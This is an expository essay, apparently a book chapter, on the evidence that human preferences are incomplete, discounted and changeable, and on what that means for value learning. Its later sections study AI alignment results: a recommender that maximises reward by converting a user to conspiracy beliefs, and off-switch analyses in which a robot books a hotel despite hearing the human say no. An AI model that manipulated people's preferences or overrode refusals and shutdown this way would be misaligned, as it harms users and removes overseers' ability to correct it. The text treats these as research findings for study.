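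Suppose Harriet gives the range 45 to 55 per cent for both bets. If the ticket has a 54 per cent chance of winning, her answer means that she ranks a coin toss between the ticket and the left bet at least as high as the ticket alone, and likewise for the right bet. If she likes to hedge, she should also rank an even mixture of these two coin tosses at least as high as the ticket. This mixture gives her the ticket half the time and otherwise one of the two bets, each equally likely. She wins half the time when she gets a bet, so her overall chance of winning is 27 + 25 = 52 per cent. She would then rank a 52 per cent chance of the prize at least as high as a 54 per cent chance, which makes no sense if she wants the prize. So a taste for hedging does not explain her answers.

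Subjects gave at least one range in 41 per cent of rounds. In 43 per cent of those rounds, or about one-sixth of all rounds, their answers contradicted even a very general model of complete preferences with hedging. Seventy-three per cent of subjects gave such contradictory answers at least once, and 42 per cent did so in three or more of the twelve rounds.

Halevy and colleagues also compared a pair of squares with a pair of rectangles of almost the same areas. Subjects picked the larger shape about equally often in both cases. With the squares, half the subjects valued both bets at exactly 50 per cent, as an indifferent person would. With the rectangles, which can differ in both height and width, only 18 per cent did so, and more subjects than with the squares gave answers that didn't fit any complete ranking in the model. Weighing one dimension against another seems to cause indecision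 that the closeness in area doesn't explain.

But one of the shapes really is larger, and everyone wants to win, so the gap is in what subjects believe. Harriet, by contrast, would still have difficulty choosing between law and music even if she knew everything about both jobs. Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles, which have known odds, are better evidence of gaps in tastes.

### How closely choices fit a utility function

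Other experiments test whether a person's choices could all come from one utility function. Suppose Harriet has £10 to spend on each of two days, and prices change between them. On Monday she buys basket A, although basket B would have cost £9. On Tuesday she buys B, although A would have cost £9.50. On each day she could have bought the other basket and had money left over, so no utility function that increases as she gets more can fit both choices.

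The efficiency index measures how serious such contradictions are. To calculate it, we shrink both budgets by the same proportion until the contradiction disappears. If Harriet had had less than £9.50 on Tuesday, she could not have afforded A, so choosing B would not show that she ranked B above A. Her index is 0.95, meaning that her inconsistency may have wasted up to 5 per cent of her budget. A perfectly consistent person has an index of 1.

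In 2014, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues used this index in a large panel of Dutch households and found higher scores among people with more income and education. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the choices of 154 subjects in an earlier laboratory experiment. The subjects repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each paying out in only one of three possible states. They knew that one state had a probability of one-third, but not how the remaining probability was divided between the other two.

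Only 20 subjects, or 13 per cent, were perfectly consistent with any utility function, and none fitted expected utility exactly. Small departures are expected over many choices, so the index is more informative than the pass rate. For expected utility, 29 per cent of subjects scored above 0.9, compared with 68 per cent for a broader class of preferences that allows people to dislike unknown odds. Dembo and colleagues found no single model that suited everyone. They also found that subjects in a similar experiment with known odds were about as consistent, so unknown odds were not the main source of the contradictions.

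A high score is weaker evidence of a complete preference than it appears. Someone who always buys equal amounts of the three assets scores a perfect 1, even if she adopted the rule because she had no idea how to compare them. These experiments also require subjects to make a choice for every budget. A low score could come from carelessness or from gaps in the subject's ranking, and the index doesn't distinguish between the two.

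### Circular choices

Amos Tversky reported a clearer challenge to transitivity in 1969. He studied a small group of subjects, chosen because they had shown signs of intransitivity in a preliminary test. He offered them a series of gambles in which the odds improved slightly and the prize fell slightly at each step. The odds of neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart, so subjects usually chose the larger prize. But when they compared the first gamble with the last, the difference in odds was obvious and they often chose the better odds, so their most frequent choices formed a cycle.

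Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober showed in 2011 that most frequent choices can form a circle even when every single choice comes from a transitive ranking. Suppose Harriet has three rankings of her pizzas, each of which applies on a third of days:

- sausage, plain, pineapple
- plain, pineapple, sausage
- pineapple, sausage, plain

Over a year, she picks sausage over plain, plain over pineapple, and pineapple over sausage, each two times in three.

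We can tell this Harriet from one whose preferences really are circular by adding up the three proportions. Any transitive ranking agrees with either one or two of the three steps in the circle, so if all her choices come from transitive rankings, the total must be between 1 and 2. Here it is exactly 2, but it would be 3 if she went round the circle every day. Regenwetter and colleagues applied conditions of this kind to Tversky's data and to new experiments, and found that changing transitive rankings could explain almost all of the results.

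This defends transitivity well but gives up the idea of a fixed ranking. A machine that watched Harriet for a year would find three rankings and no reason to treat any one of them as her true ranking. The test is also easy to pass with only three options, since two-thirds of all possible combinations of proportions lie within the limits. It gets harder with more options.

Some circular choices may instead come from missing rankings. Nielsen and Rigotti found that subjects violated transitivity in 4.0 per cent of cases when they had to choose, compared with 1.7 per cent of their strict rankings when they could abstain. Including violations that involve indifference raises the second figure to 3.3 per cent. Of the violations under forced choice, 29 per cent involved a pair that the subject had elsewhere called equal or been unable to rank. But so did 22 per cent of the cases without a violation,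 so missing rankings and ties probably account for only a small part of the inconsistency.

### Answers that the question creates

Experiments in which the way of asking changes the answer pose a stronger challenge to the idea that people have preferences. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a 1988 comparison by Tversky and colleagues. Some subjects chose between two options. Others filled in a missing figure to make the two options equally good, and the experimenters worked out from that figure which option they ranked higher. One option was the favourite of 48 per cent of the 104 people who chose directly, but of only 12 per cent of the 170 who filled in a figure. The two groups were different people, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If the subjects had a firm ranking, both methods should have revealed it.

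Even an irrelevant number can affect what people say something is worth. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people whether they would buy various goods at a price formed from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. People with higher digits tended to offer more, but the same people offered more for a better bottle of wine than for a worse one. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the ordering within a type of good makes sense but the overall level of the prices is arbitrary.

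In 2014, Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of these experiments, in which people named their price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much weaker effect. They also warned that surprising first results are more likely to be false than their statistics suggest. So it would be rash to conclude that people's valuations are generally arbitrary. To the extent that the effect is real, it undermines the rates at which people trade one kind of good for another. A complete ranking needs such rates between all kinds of goods, because it has to compare wine with money and law with music.

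People can also be wrong about what they have just chosen. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked subjects to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces. They then used sleight of hand to give some subjects the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the switch, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. This effect, called choice blindness, means that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a preference, which matters for any machine that would learn by asking people for their reasons. It doesn't prove that the subjects had no preference when they chose. The faces belonged to strangers and the choice had no consequences, so they may have forgotten which one they picked.

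### Three readings of the same data

A person who answers the same question differently on two occasions may have complete preferences and have made an error. She may instead have no ranking of those options, although she ranks many others. Or she may have had no preference until someone asked, and then built one from whatever came to mind. The simplest versions of these explanations lead to different predictions.

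| Reading | If we repeat a question several times in a row | If we show an irrelevant number first |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preference plus error | She gives the same answer, apart from slips | It has little effect |
| Incomplete preference | Her answers may vary for unranked pairs | It affects only unranked pairs |
| No preference until asked | She repeats the answer she has just formed | It has a large effect |

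In 2017, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva told subjects that they would face the same choice between gambles three times in a row. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 70 per cent of subjects still varied their answers, and Halevy and colleagues note that they did so more often when the choice was hard. Many were also willing to pay a small amount for a coin toss to decide. Neither forgetting nor a change of taste between sessions can explain these results. In later work, Agranov and Ortoleva let subjects set the probability of receiving each option, and many randomised over a wide range of values.

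These results are evidence against simple error as the explanation, but they don't establish that preferences are incomplete, because some people may want to spread their chances. Participants' willingness to pay for a coin toss suggests that some do. Cettolin and Riedl used a charge, and Halevy and colleagues a test, to try to separate this motive from incomplete preferences. In both studies, incomplete preferences best explain the behaviour of a sizeable group.

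Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) offer a more sophisticated version of the error reading. They asked people how certain they were of their valuations of gambles, and found that less certain people's valuations responded less to the odds. On their account, a person who cannot work out what a gamble is worth to her moves her answer towards a default value. She may then have a complete preference that she has trouble calculating, much as Russell says of Go. Halevy and colleagues object that subjects had no financial incentive to report their certainty accurately, and that the model predicts a single value when many people prefer to give a range. Researchers can use measured uncertainty to tell which answers to distrust, but not whether there is a true value behind them.

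No single explanation fits all the evidence. People are too consistent to be making up all their preferences when asked. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects repeated 86 per cent of their strict rankings when they had to choose, and Ariely's subjects ordered goods sensibly within each type. Error certainly explains some of the inconsistency, and perhaps most of it in simple choices. But some people say or show by their behaviour that they have no ranking, even when they understand the options and have a reason to be accurate. Most plausibly, people have firm preferences about many pairs of options, lack them in a minority of simple cases, and tend to make up an answer in those cases when they have to give one. If so, learning algorithms that treat every choice as noisy evidence of a complete preference will count some of these made-up answers as preferences.

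### From headsets to complete futures

The options in these experiments are tiny compared with complete futures. Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles consist of two sums of money, neither large enough to change anyone's life, and subjects waited three days for the result. Costa-Gomes and colleagues described each headset in a few lines copied from a shop's website.

We can't simply extrapolate from a 3 per cent rate of indecision, because experiments define indecision differently and none measures how it grows as options become larger. They do suggest that it becomes more common when options are very different or when people have to weigh one feature against another. Towns and Confluence differ in nearly every way Harriet cares about, so a gap in her preferences there would not be surprising. Towns and Camps are more like the gambles in which one option paid more regardless of the word of the day.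 Subjects ranked the better gamble higher in 89 per cent of those comparisons.

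## Surveys, market prices and repeated measurements: how far ahead people care and how long preferences last

Researchers can't keep people waiting for a century in an experiment, so to learn whether preferences reach that far, they have to ask about distant dates or look at what people pay for things that will last that long.

### The future people have in mind

In early 2004, 572 people from 24 countries filled in a web survey about the future. Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006), in *Cognitive representations of the future*, concluded from it that people think about the future less than futurists might hope. Tonn and Conrad (2007), in *Thinking About the Future*, report that the median respondent thought of a time 10 years away when they heard the word "future", and the average was just under 15. Most could clearly imagine the next two to five years, but what they imagined started to become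 less clear at ten to twenty. Yet they thought humanity should actively plan for most of the periods in the survey, out to more than 100 years.

Tonn and Conrad sent the survey to their own email contacts and to mailing lists, and asked recipients to pass it on. Three-quarters of the respondents were American and 45 per cent had a postgraduate degree. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how many people think this way, but it does show that people can support planning for a period they can't picture. Harriet could likewise rank Towns and Camps without imagining daily life in either. But people can say that humanity should plan without giving anything up, so to learn how much they care about a distant date, we have to ask what they would sacrifice for it.

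### Lives now and lives later

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, used telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households to estimate how many lives saved later the median respondent treated as equal to one life saved today. In one version, respondents heard that pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people in 25 years unless the government acted. They chose between two programmes that cost the same, one that would save the 100 people now and one that would save the 200 people later. The government could afford only one. A follow-up question made the rejected programme more attractive, and other versions used different delays.

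| Delay | Later lives equal to one life today | Implied discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% |

The yearly rate falls as the delay grows. Someone who applied the 25-year rate to a century would want more than 1,600 later lives for each life today, rather than 44. These answers conflict with stationarity, the condition that makes the discount factor constant in Koopmans's formula.

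A falling rate can also make a person change her mind simply because time passes. Suppose Harriet's trade-offs match the table now and will match it again in 50 years. One programme would save one person 50 years from now, and another would save six people 100 years from now. Today the one person counts for 1/11 of a present life and the six people count for 6/44, so she prefers the second programme. Fifty years later, she is comparing one person now with six people in 50 years. She would need eleven to make up for the one, so she switches to the first programme. A machine that recorded her earlier ranking and acted on it then would go against what she wants. (Different groups of people answered for different delays, so this reversal follows from the medians. Cropper and colleagues did not observe anyone making it.)

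Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Forty-seven per cent would rather save 100 people now than 7,000 people in 100 years. At every delay for which Cropper and colleagues plotted the answers, about 10 per cent preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer people. Some of them said they felt responsible for future generations.

The discount rates do not directly measure how little people care about future lives. In the Washington survey, 31 per cent of those who always chose the present said that technology would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15 per cent said that the future was uncertain. A person with either reason might value a life in 2090 as much as a life today but doubt that the later programme would be needed or would work. Another 32 per cent said that one should live day by day, which sounds more like valuing future lives less.

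In choices about money, doubt about being paid later can look like impatience. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting*, describe an experiment in which 82 per cent of people preferred 100 Dutch florins immediately to 110 florins in a month. When another group had only a 50 per cent chance of getting either amount, 39 per cent preferred the earlier one. Apparently, people had preferred the immediate money partly because it was certain, not only because it came sooner. Frederick and colleagues suggest that doubts about payment, inflation and the expectation of being richer later might explain all the impatience in some studies, leaving no pure preference for the present.

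Shane Frederick then tested whether the same was true of saving lives, using several versions of the question in a survey of 401 people. The implied discount rates varied widely across versions, and in many of them respondents showed no preference for present generations over future ones.

Questions about generations can reverse the usual result. In *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017) asked British adults to choose among three policies for saving lives, and among three for preventing floods. In each set, one policy helped the respondents' own generation most, another helped only their children's and grandchildren's generations, and the third, in early rounds, helped all three generations equally. Only a minority chose the policy that was best for their own generation. In *Does Society Want Policies That Benefit Future Generations?*,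 a summary published by Cambridge University Press, the researchers report that the sample was 10,000 and that one in eight made this choice when the policies saved lives.

Both ways of asking influence the answer. "In 100 years" makes people think of everything that might go wrong in a century, while "your grandchildren's generation" makes them think of their family, and an equal split looks fair to someone who hasn't thought about the matter before. Within Cropper and colleagues' surveys, the answers made sense, since more people chose the present programme when the delay was longer or when the later programme saved fewer lives. But the overall level of discounting depends on the question. Ariely and colleagues found a similar pattern when people named prices for wine. So people do seem to care about future lives, but there may be no fact about how many lives in 2120 Harriet would trade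 for one today.

We also can't infer how much people care about the future from what societies do. *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2020) raises the possibility that progress on climate change is slow because people doubt that climate policies work, rather than because they are indifferent to future people. More recently, Stylianos Syropoulos, Kyle Fiore Law and colleagues found that people who give unusual moral weight to the far future also tend to show more concern for strangers alive today, so caring about distant generations does not seem to reduce concern for the present.

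### What the market pays for the next century

Prices have an advantage over surveys because buyers risk their own money. In Britain and Singapore, a buyer can own some homes outright and others only until the end of a lease, whose original term may be 99 or 999 years. In 2015, the economists Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel compared the prices of the two kinds of home to estimate how much buyers discount benefits more than a century away.

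Suppose two homes are identical except that Harriet would own one forever and the other for 100 years. The first is worth more only because of the rent (or the saving in rent) after year 100, so the price gap measures what that distant rent is worth today. If *n* is the yearly discount rate minus the rate at which rents grow, the years after year *T* make up this share of the value of owning the home outright:

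1 / (1 + *n*)^*T*

With *n* at 2.3 per cent and *T* at 100, the share is about 10 per cent. So if the 100-year lease sells for 10 per cent less, buyers are discounting distant rents at about 2.3 per cent a year, plus the growth rate of rents. If it sold for only 1 per cent less, the discount rate would be about 4.7 per cent plus growth.

Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel found that leases of about a century sold for clearly less than outright ownership, and inferred that buyers discount very distant rents at a low rate. A general dislike of leases does not explain the lower price, because leases with many centuries left sold for about as much as outright ownership.

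People can look far less patient in other decisions. Frederick and colleagues describe how the United States, when it cut its armed forces, offered more than 60,000 people a choice between a lump sum and yearly payments. A typical offer was $22,283 immediately or $3,714 a year for 18 years. The yearly payments were worth more to anyone with a discount rate below 17.5 per cent, and the interest rate was then 7 per cent. Yet more than half of the officers and over 90 per cent of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum. Some may have needed the money and been unable to borrow it, but the contrast with the housing market remains large.

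One explanation is that home buyers don't have to care about the distant future to pay for it. If every owner of the leasehold home keeps it for ten years, then sells it, and cares about nothing beyond the sale, the first buyer will still pay less for the lease because she expects the second to pay less. The second expects the same of the third, and so on to the last buyer, who will pay less because she will lose the home when the lease ends. If each of them discounts at the same rate over her own ten years, the gap today will be 10 per cent, the same as for one immortal buyer who planned to stay throughout. A grandmother who wants the home to stay in the family might pay the same price as someone who will move in 2035, so the price doesn't distinguish between them.

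The gap has other possible causes. Lenders are wary of homes whose leases are getting short, and rents a century away are risky, so part of the discount may be compensation for risk. More fundamentally, markets price only benefits that an owner can keep or sell. Harriet could prefer that nobody be enslaved in the year 3000, but she can't buy that, so we can't learn from prices how much she cares. The housing data are good evidence that people can take distant dates into account when someone else will pay them to do so, but weak evidence that anyone's preferences reach those dates.

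### Measuring the same people again

A machine that learns what Harriet wants for 2050 will have to act on those preferences while she changes. Researchers study how much people change by repeating the same measurement on the same people.

In 2015, the economists Yating Chuang and Laura Schechter reviewed such studies and added their own data from rural Paraguay, where they had followed households for several years. People's behavior in experiments on risk and patience poorly predicted their behavior years later. Their answers to survey questions about social attitudes, such as trust, were more stable. In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues found a similar contrast in a large set of risk measures, some of which they repeated after six months. People's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks were more stable than their choices in gambling tasks.

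Low stability in an experiment could mean that preferences changed, or that the experiment measured them badly. We can tell which by comparing measurements taken far apart with measurements taken close together. Suppose two measurements of patience have a correlation of 0.6 when taken on the same day and 0.3 when taken five years apart. People's patience doesn't change much within a day, so the shortfall from 1 to 0.6 is noise. Dividing 0.3 by 0.6 gives a rough estimate of 0.5 for the correlation between people's underlying patience now and in five years, so the uncorrected 0.3 would overstate how much their patience changed.

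A high correlation can mislead in the opposite direction. It shows that the people who were most cautious before are still the most cautious. If everyone had become more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect even though every person had changed.

How long a preference lasts also depends on its kind. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Hunger or arousal can change what someone wants within hours. Personality shifts gradually during adulthood, on average towards more self-control. Values change slowly, partly as new generations replace old ones. Differences between generations are linked to how secure people's lives were when they were young.

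This partly supports the hope that preferences about complete futures are stable. Harriet's ranking of Towns above Camps presumably depends on her values, which are likely to last. But as Kanwal and Tran observe, values shape broad patterns of choice without fully determining people's choices. Harriet might value companionship for fifty years without giving a machine enough information to work out whether minds that merge are companions.

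### Whether people see the change coming

Harriet could help the machine by predicting how her preferences will change, but in 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported that people are bad at such predictions. They asked thousands of adults of different ages either how much they had changed in the past ten years or how much they expected to change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change in their personality, values and tastes, such as favourite music, than people ten years younger predicted. They called this the end-of-history illusion, because people seem to think they have finally become who they will always be.

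The comparison relies on memory, which may exaggerate past change, so the predictions could still be right. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality, using a separate survey that had measured the same people twice, but recollections of tastes are harder to check.

The other weakness is that a person can expect to change without knowing in which direction. Suppose Harriet rates jazz at 5 out of 10 and thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it 3 or 7. If asked for her future rating, her best guess is 5, so she seems to predict no change even though she is certain that her rating will move by two points. Some of the apparent illusion may therefore come from asking people for a single prediction.

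Even if Harriet foresees that she will change, she may not be able to say how. The machine then has to decide what to do with her present wishes about a time when she may no longer hold them.

### Which Harriet counts

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought this problem was fatal to the idea of giving people as much as possible of what they want. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he imagines a six-year-old boy who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. At fifty, he no longer wants to. The boy's wish was real and was about that very day, yet it would be absurd to make the man ride for the boy's sake. Brandt argued that once desires change, it is no longer clear what satisfying them as fully as possible means, and he took this as a reason to promote happiness instead.

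Counting a wish only if the person still has it when the time comes would exclude the boy's wish about the roller coaster, but also everything that Harriet wants for dates after her death. She will have no wishes in 2150, so the machine could build on her orchid meadow. Anyone who wants preferences to reach arbitrarily far into the future has to let some past wishes count, and must then explain why the boy's doesn't. One explanation could be that his wish lapsed because he changed his mind, while Harriet never changed hers. That seems right, but it makes the machine's duty to the meadow depend on what she happened to think in her last years.

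Russell's machine can't follow Brandt and switch to happiness, because its objective is to satisfy preferences. Russell cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* on whether the machine should serve the human of 2022 or of 2035. Pettigrew treats the decision somewhat like a group decision by a person's past, present and future selves. Each self has a utility function, and in his view the person should maximise a weighted average of these functions.

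Suppose that Harriet in 2022 prefers music to law, and that by 2035 she will prefer law whichever career she has chosen.

| | Harriet in 2022 | Harriet in 2035 | Average with equal weights | Average with a quarter of the weight on 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 50 | 80 | 65 | 72.5 |
| Music | 90 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |

With equal weights, she should choose music. If the earlier Harriet gets only a quarter of the weight, perhaps because the later one will spend more years in the job, she should choose law. The two careers tie when the earlier Harriet's weight is one-third.

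Pettigrew's method gives a definite answer, but someone has to supply the weights. One proposal gives more weight to selves more closely connected with the present one. Frederick's dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*, discusses the view that the stages of one life are as separate as different people, so that neglecting your own future is like neglecting someone else's. It is unclear whether this view should raise or lower the weights on future selves. If the Harriet of 2035 is a different person, the Harriet of 2022 has less self-interested reason to provide for her, but a moral reason not to sacrifice her.

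Another difficulty is that the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. We could represent the 2035 Harriet's preferences just as well with 240 and 180 as with 80 and 60. With the larger numbers and equal weights, law gets 145 and music 135, which reverses the result. To use the method, we need a way to compare how strongly the two selves feel, and their separate rankings don't provide one. Economists face the same problem when they compare two people, although memory may make the comparison easier within one life.

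The example also assumes that Harriet will prefer law in 2035 whatever happens. More plausibly, years in an orchestra would make her fonder of music and years in a law firm would make her fonder of law, so she would later approve of whichever choice she made. Russell thinks people acquire preferences partly by seeing how those around them behave and adopting the preferences that would explain it. He worries that a machine might make people's preferences easier to satisfy, and notes that culture and propaganda already mould people to comply with those in power.

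### When the machine can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), including Russell, turn this worry into a mathematical model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a machine's actions change the state of the world and earn it rewards. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can change the cognitive state as well as the world. The same event can therefore get different scores, depending on which cognitive state's reward function is used.

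In one example, a machine decides whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants the machine never to show him any, even if he becomes a believer. If he does become a believer, he will want it always to show him them, even if he later stops believing. Nothing the machine can do is best according to both his current preferences and those he would have as a believer. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous.

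Suppose the machine adds up the scores that Bob gives at each moment. The first conspiracy theory gets −100, because the original Bob is still judging. Every later one gets +100 from the new Bob. The total is zero after two steps and positive from the third onwards, so if the machine plans at least three steps ahead, its best plan is to convert him.

Carroll and colleagues prove that this result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Their theorem covers simple cases with two possible reward functions, where the person can't change back. If changing the person gives the machine a higher long-run average score than leaving him as he is, then changing him is the best plan, provided the machine looks far enough ahead. Over enough time, the higher average makes up for any finite loss from the change. For example, if the change loses 100 points once and brings one extra point a day, it makes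 up the loss after 100 days.

Shortening the machine's horizon helps in such cases, but it can cause other problems, and no horizon removes every incentive to influence people. Misleading headlines, for example, attract a user's attention now but reduce his trust later. A machine that looks only one step ahead will always choose them, while one that looks further ahead will take the lost trust into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations.

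They therefore compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early preferences |
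| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have become without the machine | It gives up improvements that only the machine could bring |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the machine may not alter how he develops | It may allow the machine to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | It ignores later harm and makes the machine less capable |
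| Privileged reward | One version the designers regard as correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Inaction may be the only option |

Taking people's initial preferences as fixed can entrench mistaken beliefs, even though it looks like the safest way to stop a machine from changing people, since the machine gains nothing from the approval of a changed Bob. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the machine meets him, it will keep him that way, and will persuade him again if he starts to doubt.

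A machine can also change a person to give him what he first wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. The machine could give him the motivation he lacks. Once he is a poet, he will hate it, and by his new standards he loses 10 points at every step. A machine that follows Derek's original preferences will make him a poet and keep encouraging him forever.

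Judging everything by the final preferences gives the machine even more freedom. It can convert Bob even if it plans only one step ahead, because only the converted Bob judges the result. Carroll and colleagues think some common ways of training assistants on people's approval come close to this.

The last objective in the table is their own proposal. The machine may act only if every version of the person that could come about would consider the result at least as good as if the machine had done nothing. Among the plans that pass this test, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. A therapy that the patient wants beforehand and approves of afterwards could pass, even though it changes him. This machine is cautious in the same way as one that steers Harriet towards a career only when her income function and her playing function agree. It also has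 the same drawback, because it can't act when the versions disagree sharply, as with Bob.

These examples are tiny, and Bob's world has only one state apart from what is going on in his head. They are enough to prove that none of the eight objectives works in every case, but they don't show how often real people would face such conflicts. The result is still serious for value learning, because Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine has full information about every version's preferences and how its actions will change them, so a better prior or more evidence would not help.

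A defender of preferences can reply that the model leaves out how people want their preferences to change. Bob might be happy to change his mind because of good evidence, but not because a machine showed him only one side of the story. The model's reward functions can't directly score a change of preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that allowing for such preferences might help to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence. They also note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. If running replaces conspiracy theories, the story is about a man who hates exercise until a patient coach gets him to love it. Most people would think better of the coach than of the machine, so the difference between the two cases must lie outside the scores.

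Kanwal and Tran focus on controlling how preferences change. They want designers to measure how a system affects the development of people's preferences, and to keep that development coherent, grounded in evidence, free of manipulation and acceptable to people on reflection. The system should also leave people more able to act when it is unclear what they want. This approach is more promising than searching for Bob's one true set of preferences, but Bob the believer may reflect on his new views and endorse them, so the system would still need a way to determine whose reflection counts. Requiring evidence helps in Bob's case because it gives a reason to distrust how he was converted. It doesn't solve the problem with Derek, who can know exactly what a poet's life would be like, want it, and stop wanting it once he has it.

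## Proofs on why no preference may be ruled out, and what behaviour can reveal

Suppose Robbie thinks it very unlikely that Harriet hates hotels, and gives this a probability of one in a million. He then notices that she sometimes sighs when a hotel booking arrives. Each sigh is twice as likely if she hates hotels as if she doesn't. Bayes' rule determines how his belief should change (the vertical bar means "given"):

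P(hypothesis | observation) = P(hypothesis) × P(observation | hypothesis) / P(observation)

Each sigh doubles the odds that she hates hotels. After 20 sighs Robbie thinks this is about as likely as not, and after 30 he is 99.9 per cent sure. If he had started with odds of one in a billion, he would have needed only about ten more sighs to be equally sure.

If he starts at zero, the right-hand side is zero however many sighs he hears, so he can never learn. Starting with a very low probability would only delay learning a little. For this reason, the statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving probability zero to anything logically possible. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. This result is also the mathematical case for Russell's instruction to designers.

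But a positive probability does not guarantee that Robbie will learn the truth. If each observation is as likely under one hypothesis as under another, his observations never change the odds between them.

### The off-switch game

Ruling out a preference can also remove a machine's reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) models a robot that has a plan and a human who can switch the robot off. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know what the plan is worth to her.

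*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which Robbie plans to book Harriet an expensive hotel. Robbie thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. If he books without asking, the expected value is 40. If he asks, there is a 90 per cent chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 45 on average. Otherwise she switches him off, which is worth 0. So asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The extra 0.5 comes from the 10 per cent of cases in which she prevents a booking worth −5 to her on average.

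If Robbie rules out values below zero, the range becomes 0 to 90. Booking and asking are then both worth 45, so he has no reason to ask. If asking took even a moment of Harriet's time, he would book straight away. If she hates the hotel, she can't correct him, because by Cromwell's rule nothing she does can make him believe it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. Suppose Harriet approves a plan exactly when it is worth at least 0 to her. Asking is then never worse than the better of the other two options. It is strictly better if Robbie gives some probability to the plan being good for her and some to its being bad. This is because asking replaces every negative payoff with 0 and leaves the rest alone. If *U* is the plan's worth to Harriet, the advantage of asking is the smaller of these two amounts:

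P(*U* > 0) × (average gain when *U* > 0)

P(*U* < 0) × (average loss when *U* < 0)

In the hotel example they are 40.5 and 0.5.

The theorem assumes that Harriet knows what the plan is worth to her and answers accordingly. It also assumes that asking her takes no time or effort, that there is only one decision, and that Robbie has no other way to learn what she wants. If he already knows exactly what the plan is worth to her, he has no use for her answer, and he should avoid asking if there is any chance that she will get it wrong.

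### Misleading answers

Neth supposes that Harriet's answer misleads Robbie with a small probability *ε*. He might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. A mistaken "no" costs her 45 on average and a mistaken "yes" costs her 5, so asking is worth:

0.9 × (1 − *ε*) × 45 − 0.1 × *ε* × 5 = 40.5 − 41*ε*

This falls below 40 once *ε* exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The threshold depends on how confident Robbie is. In Russell's original example, Robbie is much less sure about the hotel, with a range of −40 to 60, and the same calculation gives a threshold of 31 per cent.

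| Robbie's range for the booking | Value of booking at once | Value of asking, if answers are reliable | Rate of misleading answers above which he should not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| 0 to 90 | 45 | 45 | 0% |

With the middle range and a 2 per cent rate of misleading answers, Robbie would book even after hearing Harriet say no. He would think it about 84 per cent likely that she meant it, but he would expect the booking to leave her only 5 worse off if she did, and 45 better off if she didn't.

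This is consistent with the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, because in the off-switch game Robbie has to obey the answer as well as hear it. He would always be willing to listen to Harriet and then decide for himself, which Neth calls "cold comfort". Good's theorem also requires someone who maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is too hard to compute in many large problems, and a machine that suspects it will update badly can have reason to refuse information, as can a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case. A referee suggested to Neth that we could avoid building machines that are cautious in this second way. Neth replies that many people are cautious in the same way and may want their machines to be too.

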